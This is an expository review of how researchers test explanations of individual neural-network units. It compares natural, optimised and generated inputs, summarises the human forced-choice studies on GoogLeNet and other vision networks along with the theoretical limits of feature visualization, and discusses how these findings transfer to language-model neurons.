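# Synthetic and natural inputs for testing explanations of neural network units: findings from vision and their transfer to language models

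## What does it mean to test a unit's explanation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple numerical components. To understand what happens inside, researchers often pick one component and write a short description of the inputs it responds to, such as "dog faces". The description can sound right and still be wrong, so the obvious test is to run inputs that fit it through the network and check whether the component responds.

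Researchers can take those inputs from an existing dataset or make new ones. Vision researchers have compared the two options in experiments with people, measurements inside networks and automatic scoring methods. Researchers who study language models face the same choice, with sentences instead of pictures.

### Units, activations and labels

A unit is any component that responds to an input with a single number, called its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines units this broadly. Most labels describe neurons, channels of convolutional networks, or features of sparse autoencoders. A channel applies the same small filter at every position of an image, producing a grid of numbers that researchers commonly average into one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. The research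 group EleutherAI uses language models to label these features from the passages of text that activate them. In a language model, a unit has an activation at every token (a word or piece of a word).

An explanation, or label, is a short description of the inputs that activate a unit strongly. Unit 143 in the mixed4a layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, responds mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activates it shows a spoon whose texture and colour resemble a dog's coat. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) includes a synthetic image built to activate this unit strongly, which shows two eyes and some downward-curving edges. Someone who saw only that image might label the unit "dog faces", which would be close but not quite right.

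Labels for text units go wrong in much the same way. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked some of these labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, and it activated on something other than a day in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another neuron, supposedly for four-digit years, activated on 1959 but not on 2003.

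A label can fail in two ways, and each has its own measure. Recall is the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit, and "Thursday" lowers it. Precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, and the spoon lowers it. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction about the unit, whereas the definitions above treat the unit as a detector of what the label describes.

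Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show why a test should measure both recall and precision. A unit activates on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect recall, since both dogs activate the unit, but a precision of 0.67, since the cat activates it too. "Animal" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, since only three of the six animals activate the unit. Only "pet" is perfect on both measures. A test that measures only recall will therefore accept labels that are too narrow, and one that measures only precision will accept labels that are too broad.

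Both measures also need a rule for when a unit counts as active. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while tests that show people a unit's strongest inputs count only some top percentage of the dataset. The same label could do well under one rule and badly under the other. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a threshold. It pairs every input that fits the label with every input in a comparison set, and measures the share of pairs in which the fitting input activates the unit more. A value of 1 means the fitting input has the higher activation in every pair, and 0.5 is chance.

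### Where the inputs come from

A natural exemplar is a photograph or passage from a dataset that activates the unit strongly. To find exemplars, researchers run the whole dataset through the network, rank the inputs by activation and keep the top few. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists several problems with this method. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, nobody can tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Researchers often look at the nine strongest images, which may show only one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit. The most informative image may also be missing from the dataset, a limit that *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) attributes to dataset-based methods in general.

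An optimised input comes from a search that changes an image step by step to raise the unit's activation. The search is called activation maximization, and the resulting image is called a feature visualization.

Generated inputs are made from the unit's label. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives a label such as "dog faces" to a text-to-image model, which generates matching pictures. For a text unit, a language model writes sentences that fit the label. Neither model has access to the unit.

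### How activation maximization works

The technique and its name go back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They had started from natural exemplars and found them awkward, because it was unclear how many to keep or how to work out what they had in common. They then noticed that nothing forced them to search only among existing images. One can treat the image itself as the thing to solve for. In the form that later work uses, the problem is

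$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big( f(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

where *x* is an image, *f(x)* is the unit's activation, *R(x)* is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is the regularization term.

The search runs as a loop:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. The network's weights stay fixed.
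4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation and lowers the penalty.
5. Repeat until the activation stops growing or a set number of steps has passed.

Steps 3 and 4 together make the update rule that Nguyen and colleagues give:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The two ε values are step sizes. The procedure works like training a network, except that it changes the input instead of the weights. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each image.

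Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall size (the norm) of the image, rescaling it after every step, instead of using a penalty term. This was enough for small networks and small images. On handwritten digits and patches of natural images, most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern.

Very few possible images look like photographs, so on larger networks a search that rewards only activation tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) calls such images "neural illusions" and places them far outside the range of natural images. Olah and colleagues attribute part of the noise to the way networks shrink an image between layers, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though they say they don't fully understand it.

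Regularization pushes the search back towards images that people can interpret. One method penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. More recently, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) holds the strength of each spatial frequency constant and lets the search change only how the frequencies line up.

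Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum of regularization, from unregularized noise to plain dataset search. Stronger regularization makes the picture more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a detail comes from the unit or from the regularization.

Searches from different starting points often converge on similar images, which show only one facet of what the unit responds to. This is how the "dog faces" mistake could happen with unit 143. When Olah and colleagues added a term that favours differences between the images in a batch, some of the images showed fur but no eyes. Optimised images also tend to activate units more strongly than natural images do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model of brain responses, and the optimised image activated the modelled face area about four times as strongly as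 a portrait photograph did.

Some versions of the search use a generative model, which makes it harder to distinguish optimised inputs from generated ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method in which an image generator turns a short code into a realistic picture, and the search adjusts the code rather than the pixels. The result is still an optimised input because the unit's gradient guides every step. An optimised input activates the unit because the search adjusted it to do so, so it is useful for guessing a label but much less useful for catching a wrong one. A generated input may fail to activate the unit, either because the label is wrong or because the generator drew the labelled object badly. A good test has to distinguish these two causes.

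### References, queries and controls

Inputs differ in their role in the test as well as in their source. A person or a model looks at a reference input to learn what the unit responds to. A query input is then used to test a prediction about the unit. A control input does not fit the label and serves as a baseline that the query should exceed.

The human experiments in vision vary the reference images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people either optimised or natural references and asked which of two further images, always photographs, would activate the unit more. *VITAL* (2025) is a partial exception because one task in its 58-participant study tested the optimised image itself, by asking people how well it matched natural references.

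Some tests use generated inputs as queries. Kopf and colleagues compare a unit's activations on generated pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs, and *LINE* (2026) makes the same comparison. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does the equivalent for language models with generated sentences. It separately has a model rate how well natural passages fit the label. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses both kinds of score. Generated text can also serve as a reference. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that labels improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them.

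Researchers choose controls in different ways. Puri and colleagues take theirs from natural text because, they argue, telling a model to avoid a concept is like telling someone not to think of pink elephants. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) instead asks a model for neutral sentences on an unrelated topic. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) generates pictures of closely related concepts, which makes the test harder. For example, random photographs would probably fail to show that "dog faces" is the wrong explanation for unit 143, since most of them contain no fur. Pictures of cats would be more likely to show the error.

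| Role | Natural | Optimised | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Borowski and colleagues | Borowski and colleagues | OpenAI |
| Query | Borowski and colleagues; Puri and colleagues | *VITAL* | Kopf and colleagues; Puri and colleagues |
| Control | Kopf and colleagues; Puri and colleagues | – | *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*; *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* |

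A result from one row does not settle a question in another. Borowski and colleagues found that natural references helped people more than optimised ones did. That finding concerns how well people learn from a strange picture, so it isn't evidence against synthetic images in general. When a generated picture serves as a query, nobody has to learn anything from it. The test then depends on whether the network responds to a drawn dog as it would to a photographed one, which an experiment on references doesn't measure.

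### The case for each kind of input

The main argument for synthetic inputs is that they can separate features that occur together in photographs. Dog faces nearly always come with fur, and birds often come with branches. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what accompanies the cause, because adding a branch doesn't help the optimisation unless it increases the activation. Generated inputs offer cruder control, since one can ask for a bird without a branch.

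Synthetic inputs also help with rare cases. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If a test draws five random passages from a corpus, and a share *p* of passages contain "2001", the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* when *p* is small. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test would miss the error about 99.5% of the time. A model that writes examples from the label would produce "2001" immediately.

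Borowski and colleagues used natural images as queries because practical uses of explanations require an understanding of decisions about natural inputs. They anticipated the objection that this gives natural reference images an unfair advantage, and replied that the task reflects the purpose of explanations. Their reply supports using natural references to predict responses to photographs, but it leaves open whether optimised images misdescribe the unit or describe a part of its behaviour that photographs seldom trigger. Olah and colleagues grant that datasets have a big advantage in variety, and that they show inputs that activate a unit weakly or moderately as well as the extremes.

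Much of the disagreement is about which inputs the network will receive in use. A dataset only approximates those inputs, and Räuker and colleagues point out that test sets typically fail to cover everything a deployed system may face, including inputs designed to fool it. In a photo-sorting program, a unit's response to noise that no camera would record hardly matters, but it matters much more if an attacker can choose the image.

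## Do optimised images help people predict a unit's response to photographs?

There is good experimental evidence, at least for photographs, that natural reference images help people more than optimised ones. Borowski and colleagues were the first to test how well people can predict the activations of units inside a network, rather than its final output. They included natural images only as a baseline, and were surprised when people did better with them.

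### The forced-choice experiments

The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Each trial concerned one channel. In the standard version, the right side of the screen showed nine reference images that activate the channel strongly, and the left side showed nine that push its activation as low as possible. Two new photographs, the queries, appeared in the middle. One activates the channel strongly, and the other has one of the lowest activations in the dataset. Participants had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They had unlimited time, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and were told after each trial whether they were right.

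The references were optimised images, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, in some blocks of trials and photographs in others. The first experiment also had blocks with no references.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how well people could do under favourable conditions, so they took the queries from the extremes of a ranking of 50,000 photographs for each channel. In the standard version, the weak query came from the bottom 20 and the strong one ranked between 91st and 110th from the top. Two photographs picked at random would usually differ much less, and the researchers warn that their accuracy figures may not hold for less extreme queries.

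Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels from nine layers. They chose correctly in 82% (±4) of trials with optimised references and 92% (±2) with natural ones, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references they did little better than chance, so optimised images do help. However, participants made more than twice as many mistakes with optimised images as with natural ones. They were also less confident with optimised images, and took about 3.7 seconds longer on the trials they got right. Natural references worked better in most layers, from early ones that respond to stripes and colours to later ones that respond to parts of objects.

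A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, included the same display of nine strong and nine weak references. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the comparison online with 260 people, half of whom saw one kind of reference and half the other.

| Experiment | Participants | Channels | Optimised references | Natural references |
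|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 | 45 | 82% | 92% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 23 | 80 | 72% | 91% |
| Online replication | 260 | 9 | 65% | 84% |

The first experiment gives the best-known figures, but it is the most favourable to optimised images. Accuracy was 10 points higher with natural images than with optimised ones in that experiment, and 19 points higher in the other two. Accuracy with optimised images fell from 82% in the first experiment to 72% in the second. Some of that drop may be because three quarters of the channels in the second experiment were new, although accuracy with natural images barely changed. All three experiments used the same network, but a later replication, discussed in the next section, covered nine networks.

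### What made the task easier or harder

Papers that use feature visualization often present a unit with a single optimised image, which turns out to be a poor way to do it. When participants in the second experiment saw only one strongly activating reference, they were right 64% of the time with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. (The abstract gives 65% for the optimised image.) Showing nine strongly and nine weakly activating references instead raised accuracy by 8 percentage points for optimised images and 18 for photographs. Participants did better with photographs in all four displays that Borowski and colleagues tried.

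A likely reason is that extra photographs narrow down which part of the scene matters. If nine photographs show different animals in different places and all have spots, the unit probably responds to spots. Extra optimised images helped people less, even though they should narrow things down in the same way and the researchers used the term that favours differences within a batch.

The weakly activating references also helped. Several participants said they relied on ruling out the wrong answer. If one query clearly resembled the weak references, the other had to be right. Some of the accuracy in the standard display therefore comes from recognising what the unit does not respond to. A label such as "dog faces" does not include this information, so the 92% does not measure how well people could have described the unit.

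Expertise made no detectable difference to how well people did in the second experiment, where 13 of the 23 participants had no background in convolutional networks. Experts and non-experts both did better with natural reference images than with optimised ones.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published examples give a misleading impression, since researchers tend to publish the optimised images that look clearest. Of the 45 channels in the first experiment, nine had been hand-picked as easy to interpret, either by Olah and colleagues or by Borowski and colleagues. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two kinds of reference (p = 0.035), but not for optimised (p = 0.18) or natural (p = 0.59) references alone. With only nine hand-picked channels, the experiment can rule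 out a large effect but not a modest one. Even on these channels, people did better with natural references than with optimised ones.

Results varied a lot between units around these averages. For one channel in the layer mixed4d, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised references, while nine did with natural ones. For a channel in mixed5b, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to draw firm conclusions from either case, but the second suggests that someone who looks only at photographs could occasionally miss the more helpful picture. The researchers had the impression that channels were hard when the references looked too diverse, or when what they had in common didn't match any familiar concept.

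Participants also rated how well a set of optimised images explained a set of strongly activating photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. These ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, even though all three channels came from a selection of easily interpretable ones. A few people said the optimised images were exhausting to make sense of.

### Do natural references win because the queries are natural?

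Natural reference images have an advantage in this task because the queries are also photographs. On a web page about the study, Borowski and colleagues explain that the question amounts to which of the two query images in the middle is more similar to the reference images on the right. Someone could answer it by matching colours, backgrounds or the general look of a scene, without understanding what the unit responds to.

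Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly for understanding natural inputs. They also note that advocates of feature visualization count it as a strength that optimised images don't have to look like photographs, because this supposedly lets the images show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the extra precision should have helped people predict responses to photographs, and it didn't.

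This reply defends the task well, since anyone who wants to know how a unit will respond to photographs should start by looking at photographs, whatever the reason they help. But it leaves open why they help, which matters for applying the finding to other kinds of input.

One possible reason is the matching just described. In the simplest case, a participant sees nine photographs of frogs and picks the query with a frog in it. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this in a later experiment on the same network and found that the references seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query. People can't have matched much by category in that experiment, though they could still have matched colours and textures.

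Another possible explanation is that people are used to photographs. An optimised image might contain all the relevant information in a form that takes practice to read. The results on expertise count somewhat against this, since people who had worked with feature visualizations didn't do clearly better than people who hadn't. However, these subgroups were very small, some with only one member.

Optimised images may also show something more extreme than any photograph contains, since the ones in the experiment activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the natural references did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation reached the level of the photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly showed anything recognisable, so lowering the activation is not enough to make an optimised image comparable to a photograph.

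To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the queries as well as the references. If natural references helped more because they were the same kind of image as the queries, optimised references should help more when the queries are also optimised. If people just find photographs easier to read, natural references might still help more. Borowski and colleagues did not test optimised queries.

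Without one, their experiment also can't show whether synthetic images make good queries, a question that only measurements inside the network can settle.

### Do optimised images isolate causes?

Choosing between two unrelated photographs is a poor test of Olah and colleagues' claim that optimised images separate the cause of an activation from what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a person who thinks it responds to whole dog faces will still pick the photograph with the dog. After the first study, comments about causes from reviewers and audiences led Zimmermann and colleagues to design a second one.

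The researchers reasoned that someone who understands what causes an activation should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image is covered. They took a photograph that activates a channel very strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. The patch measured 90 by 90 pixels, about 40% of the image's width, and had the average colour of the pixels underneath. The researchers tried every possible position, then placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. The participant saw nine references and had to say which copy activates the unit more.

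This design also removes part of the advantage that natural references had before. Both queries are copies of the same photograph, so the person can't choose between them by their general resemblance to the references and has to work out which part of the scene matters.

The study recruited 323 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of five conditions: optimised references, natural references, a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images, photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most, or no references. The analysis used 50 people per condition who had passed checks on attention and effort. The two lead authors also did every trial to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

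| References | Crowdworkers | The two lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The crowdworkers' figures have margins of 3 or 4 points. Zimmermann and colleagues report 68% for optimised references in their abstract but 67% in their results section and chart, so 67% is the figure to use. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that every kind of reference helped a little compared with none, and no kind helped significantly more than another. This includes the mixture, which the researchers had hoped would combine the precision of optimised images with the familiarity of photographs.

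A score of 67% is also less impressive than it sounds, because simple rules that ignore the unit altogether do nearly as well:

- Always choosing the copy whose patch lies further from the centre of the image is right 49% of the time.
- Choosing the copy whose patch hides the region that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of eye movements, gives 61%.
- Choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform region, such as blue sky, gives 63%.
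- Choosing the copy that hides less of the main object also gives 63%.

The last figure is the average score of three of the researchers, who each judged every photograph. With a majority vote instead, the same rule reached 70%, higher than any group of crowdworkers. The network learned to recognise objects, so it isn't surprising that its units tend to respond to a photograph's main object. People can use this to predict responses without any references.

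Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much people agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.33 among people who saw natural references, 0.28 among people who saw none, and 0.14 among people who saw optimised ones. The researchers suggest that people draw more consistent information from photographs because they are more familiar with them. People without references may also rely on similar common-sense rules, and optimised images may disrupt this habit without giving everyone the same idea to replace it.

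### How much this says about causes

In the study, people did not find the important patch more often after seeing optimised images than after seeing photographs. This undermines one version of the claim that optimised images isolate causes, namely that they show people the cause more clearly than photographs do.

An optimised image might still contain only things that raise the unit's activation, even if people can't interpret it. The experiment measured what people understood, so it can't distinguish a misleading image from an accurate one that is hard to interpret. This distinction may not matter much to someone who writes a label by looking at the image, since the label will be no better than their interpretation. But it would matter for a program that could extract the information in some other way.

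Another limit is the size of the patch, which covers about 16% of the image, often enough to hide a dog's eyes together with the surrounding fur. A participant who thinks the unit responds to eyes and one who thinks it responds to fur could then give the same answer. Yet optimised images are supposed to help most with distinctions like this. Unit 143, for example, looked like a detector of dog faces but responds to fur. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that patches of a fixed size and shape can't precisely cover the decisive part of an image, and they suggest that later studies try more complex changes.

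The task was also close to impossible for some units, and on many units people did only slightly better than chance whichever references they saw. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, which varied a lot even though all the photographs were strong activators. One of the easier channels seemed to respond to yellow and black, and people could see this in both the photographs and the optimised images. If a large share of the trials were too hard for anyone, averaging could have hidden a real difference between the kinds of reference. Natural references may have lost their lead because their earlier advantage came from general resemblance, or because the task was harder.

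Covering part of an image with a grey or brown square does not appear to have disrupted the whole network, even though such squares don't occur in ordinary photographs. The network's five most likely classes before and after covering agreed for 97.8% of the images.

### Newer visualization methods

Both studies date from 2021 or earlier and used the method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. Borowski and colleagues left open whether other methods would do better. Several other methods now exist, and some address the problems that participants complained about.

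Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tackled the noise. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). When they applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, the resulting images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at the average for ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

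$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big]$$

Here *r* is the fixed magnitudes and *φ* the phases. The function 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, *τ* is a random crop with added noise, and *f* is the unit's activation. The search can no longer fill the image with high-frequency noise, and the penalty term and the weight λ are unnecessary. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

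Fel and colleagues used automatic scores to compare MACO with the 2017 method and with a search over pixels. One of these, the plausibility score, measures how close a visualization of a class is to real images of that class. The scores work only for a network's final outputs, whereas the human experiments of 2021 tested channels in intermediate layers. Fel and colleagues sensibly left out methods that use a trained image generator, since a generator makes almost anything look realistic and would score well on realism even if its images weren't informative.

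*Feature Accentuation* (2024) changes the starting point. Its search begins from a photograph instead of noise, and the penalty keeps the result close to that photograph as an early layer of the network represents it:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \Big( f(\tau(x)) - \lambda \, \big\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \big\rVert \Big)$$

In this formula *x₀* is the original photograph and *f_ℓ* is the activity of the chosen layer. The result looks like the photograph with certain details exaggerated. In a picture of an iguana, for example, one can exaggerate the details that push the network towards each of several classes. According to the paper, the accentuated images also pass through the network in much the same way as photographs, unlike ordinary feature visualizations.

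Accentuation looks like a better match for the patch task, since an accentuated image can point to the relevant part of a particular photograph. It can also mislead. Optimising the iguana picture to raise the output for "school bus" produces features of a school bus, although the network detected none in the original. The proposed remedy is a mask that shows the changes only where the original photograph was already contributing to the activation.

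None of this evidence reverses the 2021 results. MACO's automatic scores compare optimised images only with each other. *Feature Accentuation* includes a human experiment that supports the method's usefulness, but a useful method may still help people less than a set of good photographs. The matching task in *VITAL* uses photographs as the standard for judging optimised images and doesn't test them as an alternative. A study that compares a new method only with an older one, or with no reference images, could show real progress without measuring the gap with photographs.

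Testing a new visualization method directly would take fairly little work, because each crowdworker in the experiment of Zimmermann and colleagues saw only one kind of reference. Researchers could add the method as a sixth condition without repeating the other five. The method would need to beat the 67% that people reached with photographs, and preferably also the 70% that the main-object rule reached by majority vote.

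## How much do a unit's strongest inputs reveal about the rest of its behaviour?

The forced-choice experiments took both their references and their queries from the ends of each unit's activation range. People who do well on them have learned to recognise the photographs that activate a unit most, but a label usually implies more. "Dog faces", for example, suggests how the unit will respond to ordinary photographs of dogs, many of which may activate it only moderately. Later studies found that knowledge of the extremes carries over poorly to the rest of the range.

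### Natural references in other networks

The original result, 92% accuracy with natural references against 82% with optimised ones, came from GoogLeNet alone, so it might not have held for other networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task on nine networks. They mainly wanted to know whether larger networks or larger datasets make units easier to understand, so they chose networks ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, and one was trained to resist adversarial changes to its input.

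The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. In total, over 1,900 crowdworkers gave more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. The main results use only the responses that passed every quality check, about 76,000 of them.

Researchers had tuned the standard method for producing optimised images on GoogLeNet, and its settings worked poorly on other networks. Sometimes even two units in the same layer needed different settings. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit, and made sure that the optimised images activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs did. They left out optimised images for the two vision transformers, because no generally accepted method existed for them, so the comparison between optimised images and photographs as references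 covers seven networks.

Natural references helped people more than optimised images did in all seven networks, and accuracy with natural references was about 80% in each. Optimised images seemed most likely to help with the adversarially trained network, since earlier work had argued that such networks produce clearer visualizations. People did significantly better with its optimised images than with those of the ordinary version of the same network, ResNet-50, but they still did far better with photographs.

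In almost all the networks, people working from photographs were right more often when they felt sure. This was true of at most two networks when people worked from optimised images, so someone who relies on these images gets little warning from their own confidence when they have misread one.

Greater scale did not make units easier to understand. None of the newer networks improved on GoogLeNet, and the units in ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder to understand.

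### Queries from further down the ranking

The 80% accuracy is for queries that were about as easy as they could be. For each unit, the researchers ranked about a million photographs by activation and took the references from the top 180 and the strong query from the next 20. They then repeated the experiment with the same references but less extreme queries, on ResNet-50 and on a version of it trained on the larger dataset.

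| Difficulty | Source of the strong query | Photographs per million that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the references | About 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | About 10,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | About 50,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | About 150,000 |

With natural references, accuracy dropped sharply at the step from easy to medium and kept falling after that. With optimised references, which the researchers tried only on the ordinary ResNet-50, it fell close to chance at the first step. They plotted these accuracies without printing exact figures. (The chart by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel labels the harder optimised condition "Hard", but their text and caption describe the step to medium, which is the likelier reading.)

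The medium condition is not very demanding, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does. If people struggle to recognise such a photograph just after seeing nine of the unit's strongest images, a label based on those nine probably won't predict much about how the unit responds to the other 99%.

Accuracy fell for almost every unit, and the size of the fall depended little on how well people did on the easy task. So a unit with very clear top images isn't necessarily well understood. Because of an oversight, the sampled units differed slightly between difficulty levels, but the 63 units tested at every level show the same decline.

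There are two possible explanations for the drop. The photographs that activate the unit more weakly might show the same thing less prominently, such as a small dog in the background, in which case the label is correct but hard for a person to apply. Or they might activate the unit for some other reason, in which case the label is incomplete.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered a version of the second explanation. If the distribution of a unit's activations had a separate peak at the top end, the references and the harder queries could come from different peaks, and the task would be unfair. They plotted the activations of 15 random units and found a single hump with a smooth tail, so they expected a unit to behave similarly across its whole range. The check is reasonable, but the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which wasn't one of the two networks tested in the harder conditions, and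 a single hump can still contain two kinds of image.

### Two units with the same extremes

Some of the difficulty is a matter of logic and would remain even if people could interpret every image perfectly. Suppose that a unit's activation depends on only two things, the amount of fur in a picture (*x₁*) and how clearly it shows eyes (*x₂*), both measured from 0 to 1. Here are two possible units:

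$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 \qquad\qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Both units reach their maximum of 1 on a picture with plenty of fur and clear eyes, and their minimum of 0 on a picture with neither. A perfect search would therefore return the same two images for both. But a picture of fur without eyes gives 0.9 for *f* and 0.1 for *g*. Someone who has seen only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units, and will be wrong by at least 0.4 about one of them. Someone could easily make this kind of mistake about unit 143, the fur detector that looked like a detector of dog faces.

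Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved general results of this type in *Don't trust your eyes*. They treat an input as a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and a unit as a function *f* that turns the list into an activation between 0 and 1. They generously assume that feature visualization finds the true maximum and minimum. The user receives the two extreme inputs and the activation at each, together written Φ(*f*). A decoder *D* is any rule that uses Φ(*f*) to make a prediction for every other input.

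One decoder is always available. The user can ignore the images and predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation every time, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Their first theorem is that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every unit *f* and every decoder *D*, there is another unit *f′* with the same extremes, Φ(*f′*) = Φ(*f*), for which

$$\big\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \big\rVert_\infty \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

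The left side is the largest error the decoder makes on any input. In the fur example, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would raise the unavoidable error from 0.4 to 0.49, which is close to half the range.

Knowing more about the unit usually doesn't help. The theorem still holds if the user knows that *f* is part of a neural network, even one trained to minimise its error on a dataset. It also holds for piecewise linear functions and for functions that never decrease when an input value increases.

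A second theorem covers an easier question, whether the activation for a new input lies closer to the maximum or to the minimum. No decoder can guarantee the right answer to that either, for any of these classes or for convex functions. The exceptions are very restrictive:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the extremes guarantee a good prediction of the activation? | Can they show which extreme it is closer to? |
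|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more input numbers plus a constant | No | No |
| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is a straight-line function of one number | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row about a limited rate of change is the most relevant to the human experiments. People who match queries to references assume that similar images produce similar activations, and a small rate of change would roughly guarantee this. The assumption seems to work well near the top of the activation range and much less well at lower activations.

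These worst-case results establish that a misleading *f′* exists, but not how often training produces one. People do better than chance with real references, so real units must be more predictable than the worst case. The formula also measures error at the single worst input, which could be a noise pattern that nobody would ever feed to the network. Geirhos and colleagues state that similar results hold for average errors, with constants that depend on the number of input dimensions. The theorems rule out the claim that extremes are enough in principle, but experiments are needed to show how far they fall short in practice.

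The argument applies to sentences as well as photographs, because it requires only that each input has an activation and that two units can respond alike to inputs at the extremes but differently to others. It holds for both natural exemplars and optimised images. Showing nine strong inputs instead of one doesn't weaken it, since the unit's responses to all other inputs are still unconstrained.

The exception for a small rate of change does depend on the type of input, because it requires a distance between inputs. There is an obvious way to measure distance between two lists of pixel values but not between two sentences, although one could define a distance between the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. The fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile is also specific to images, since it depends on what people notice in photographs.

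### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs?

A label that covers only a unit's strongest inputs might be enough if those are the inputs that matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They removed the neurons (channels) of ResNet-50 one at a time, by setting the activation to zero, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account) changed on each image of the ImageNet validation set.

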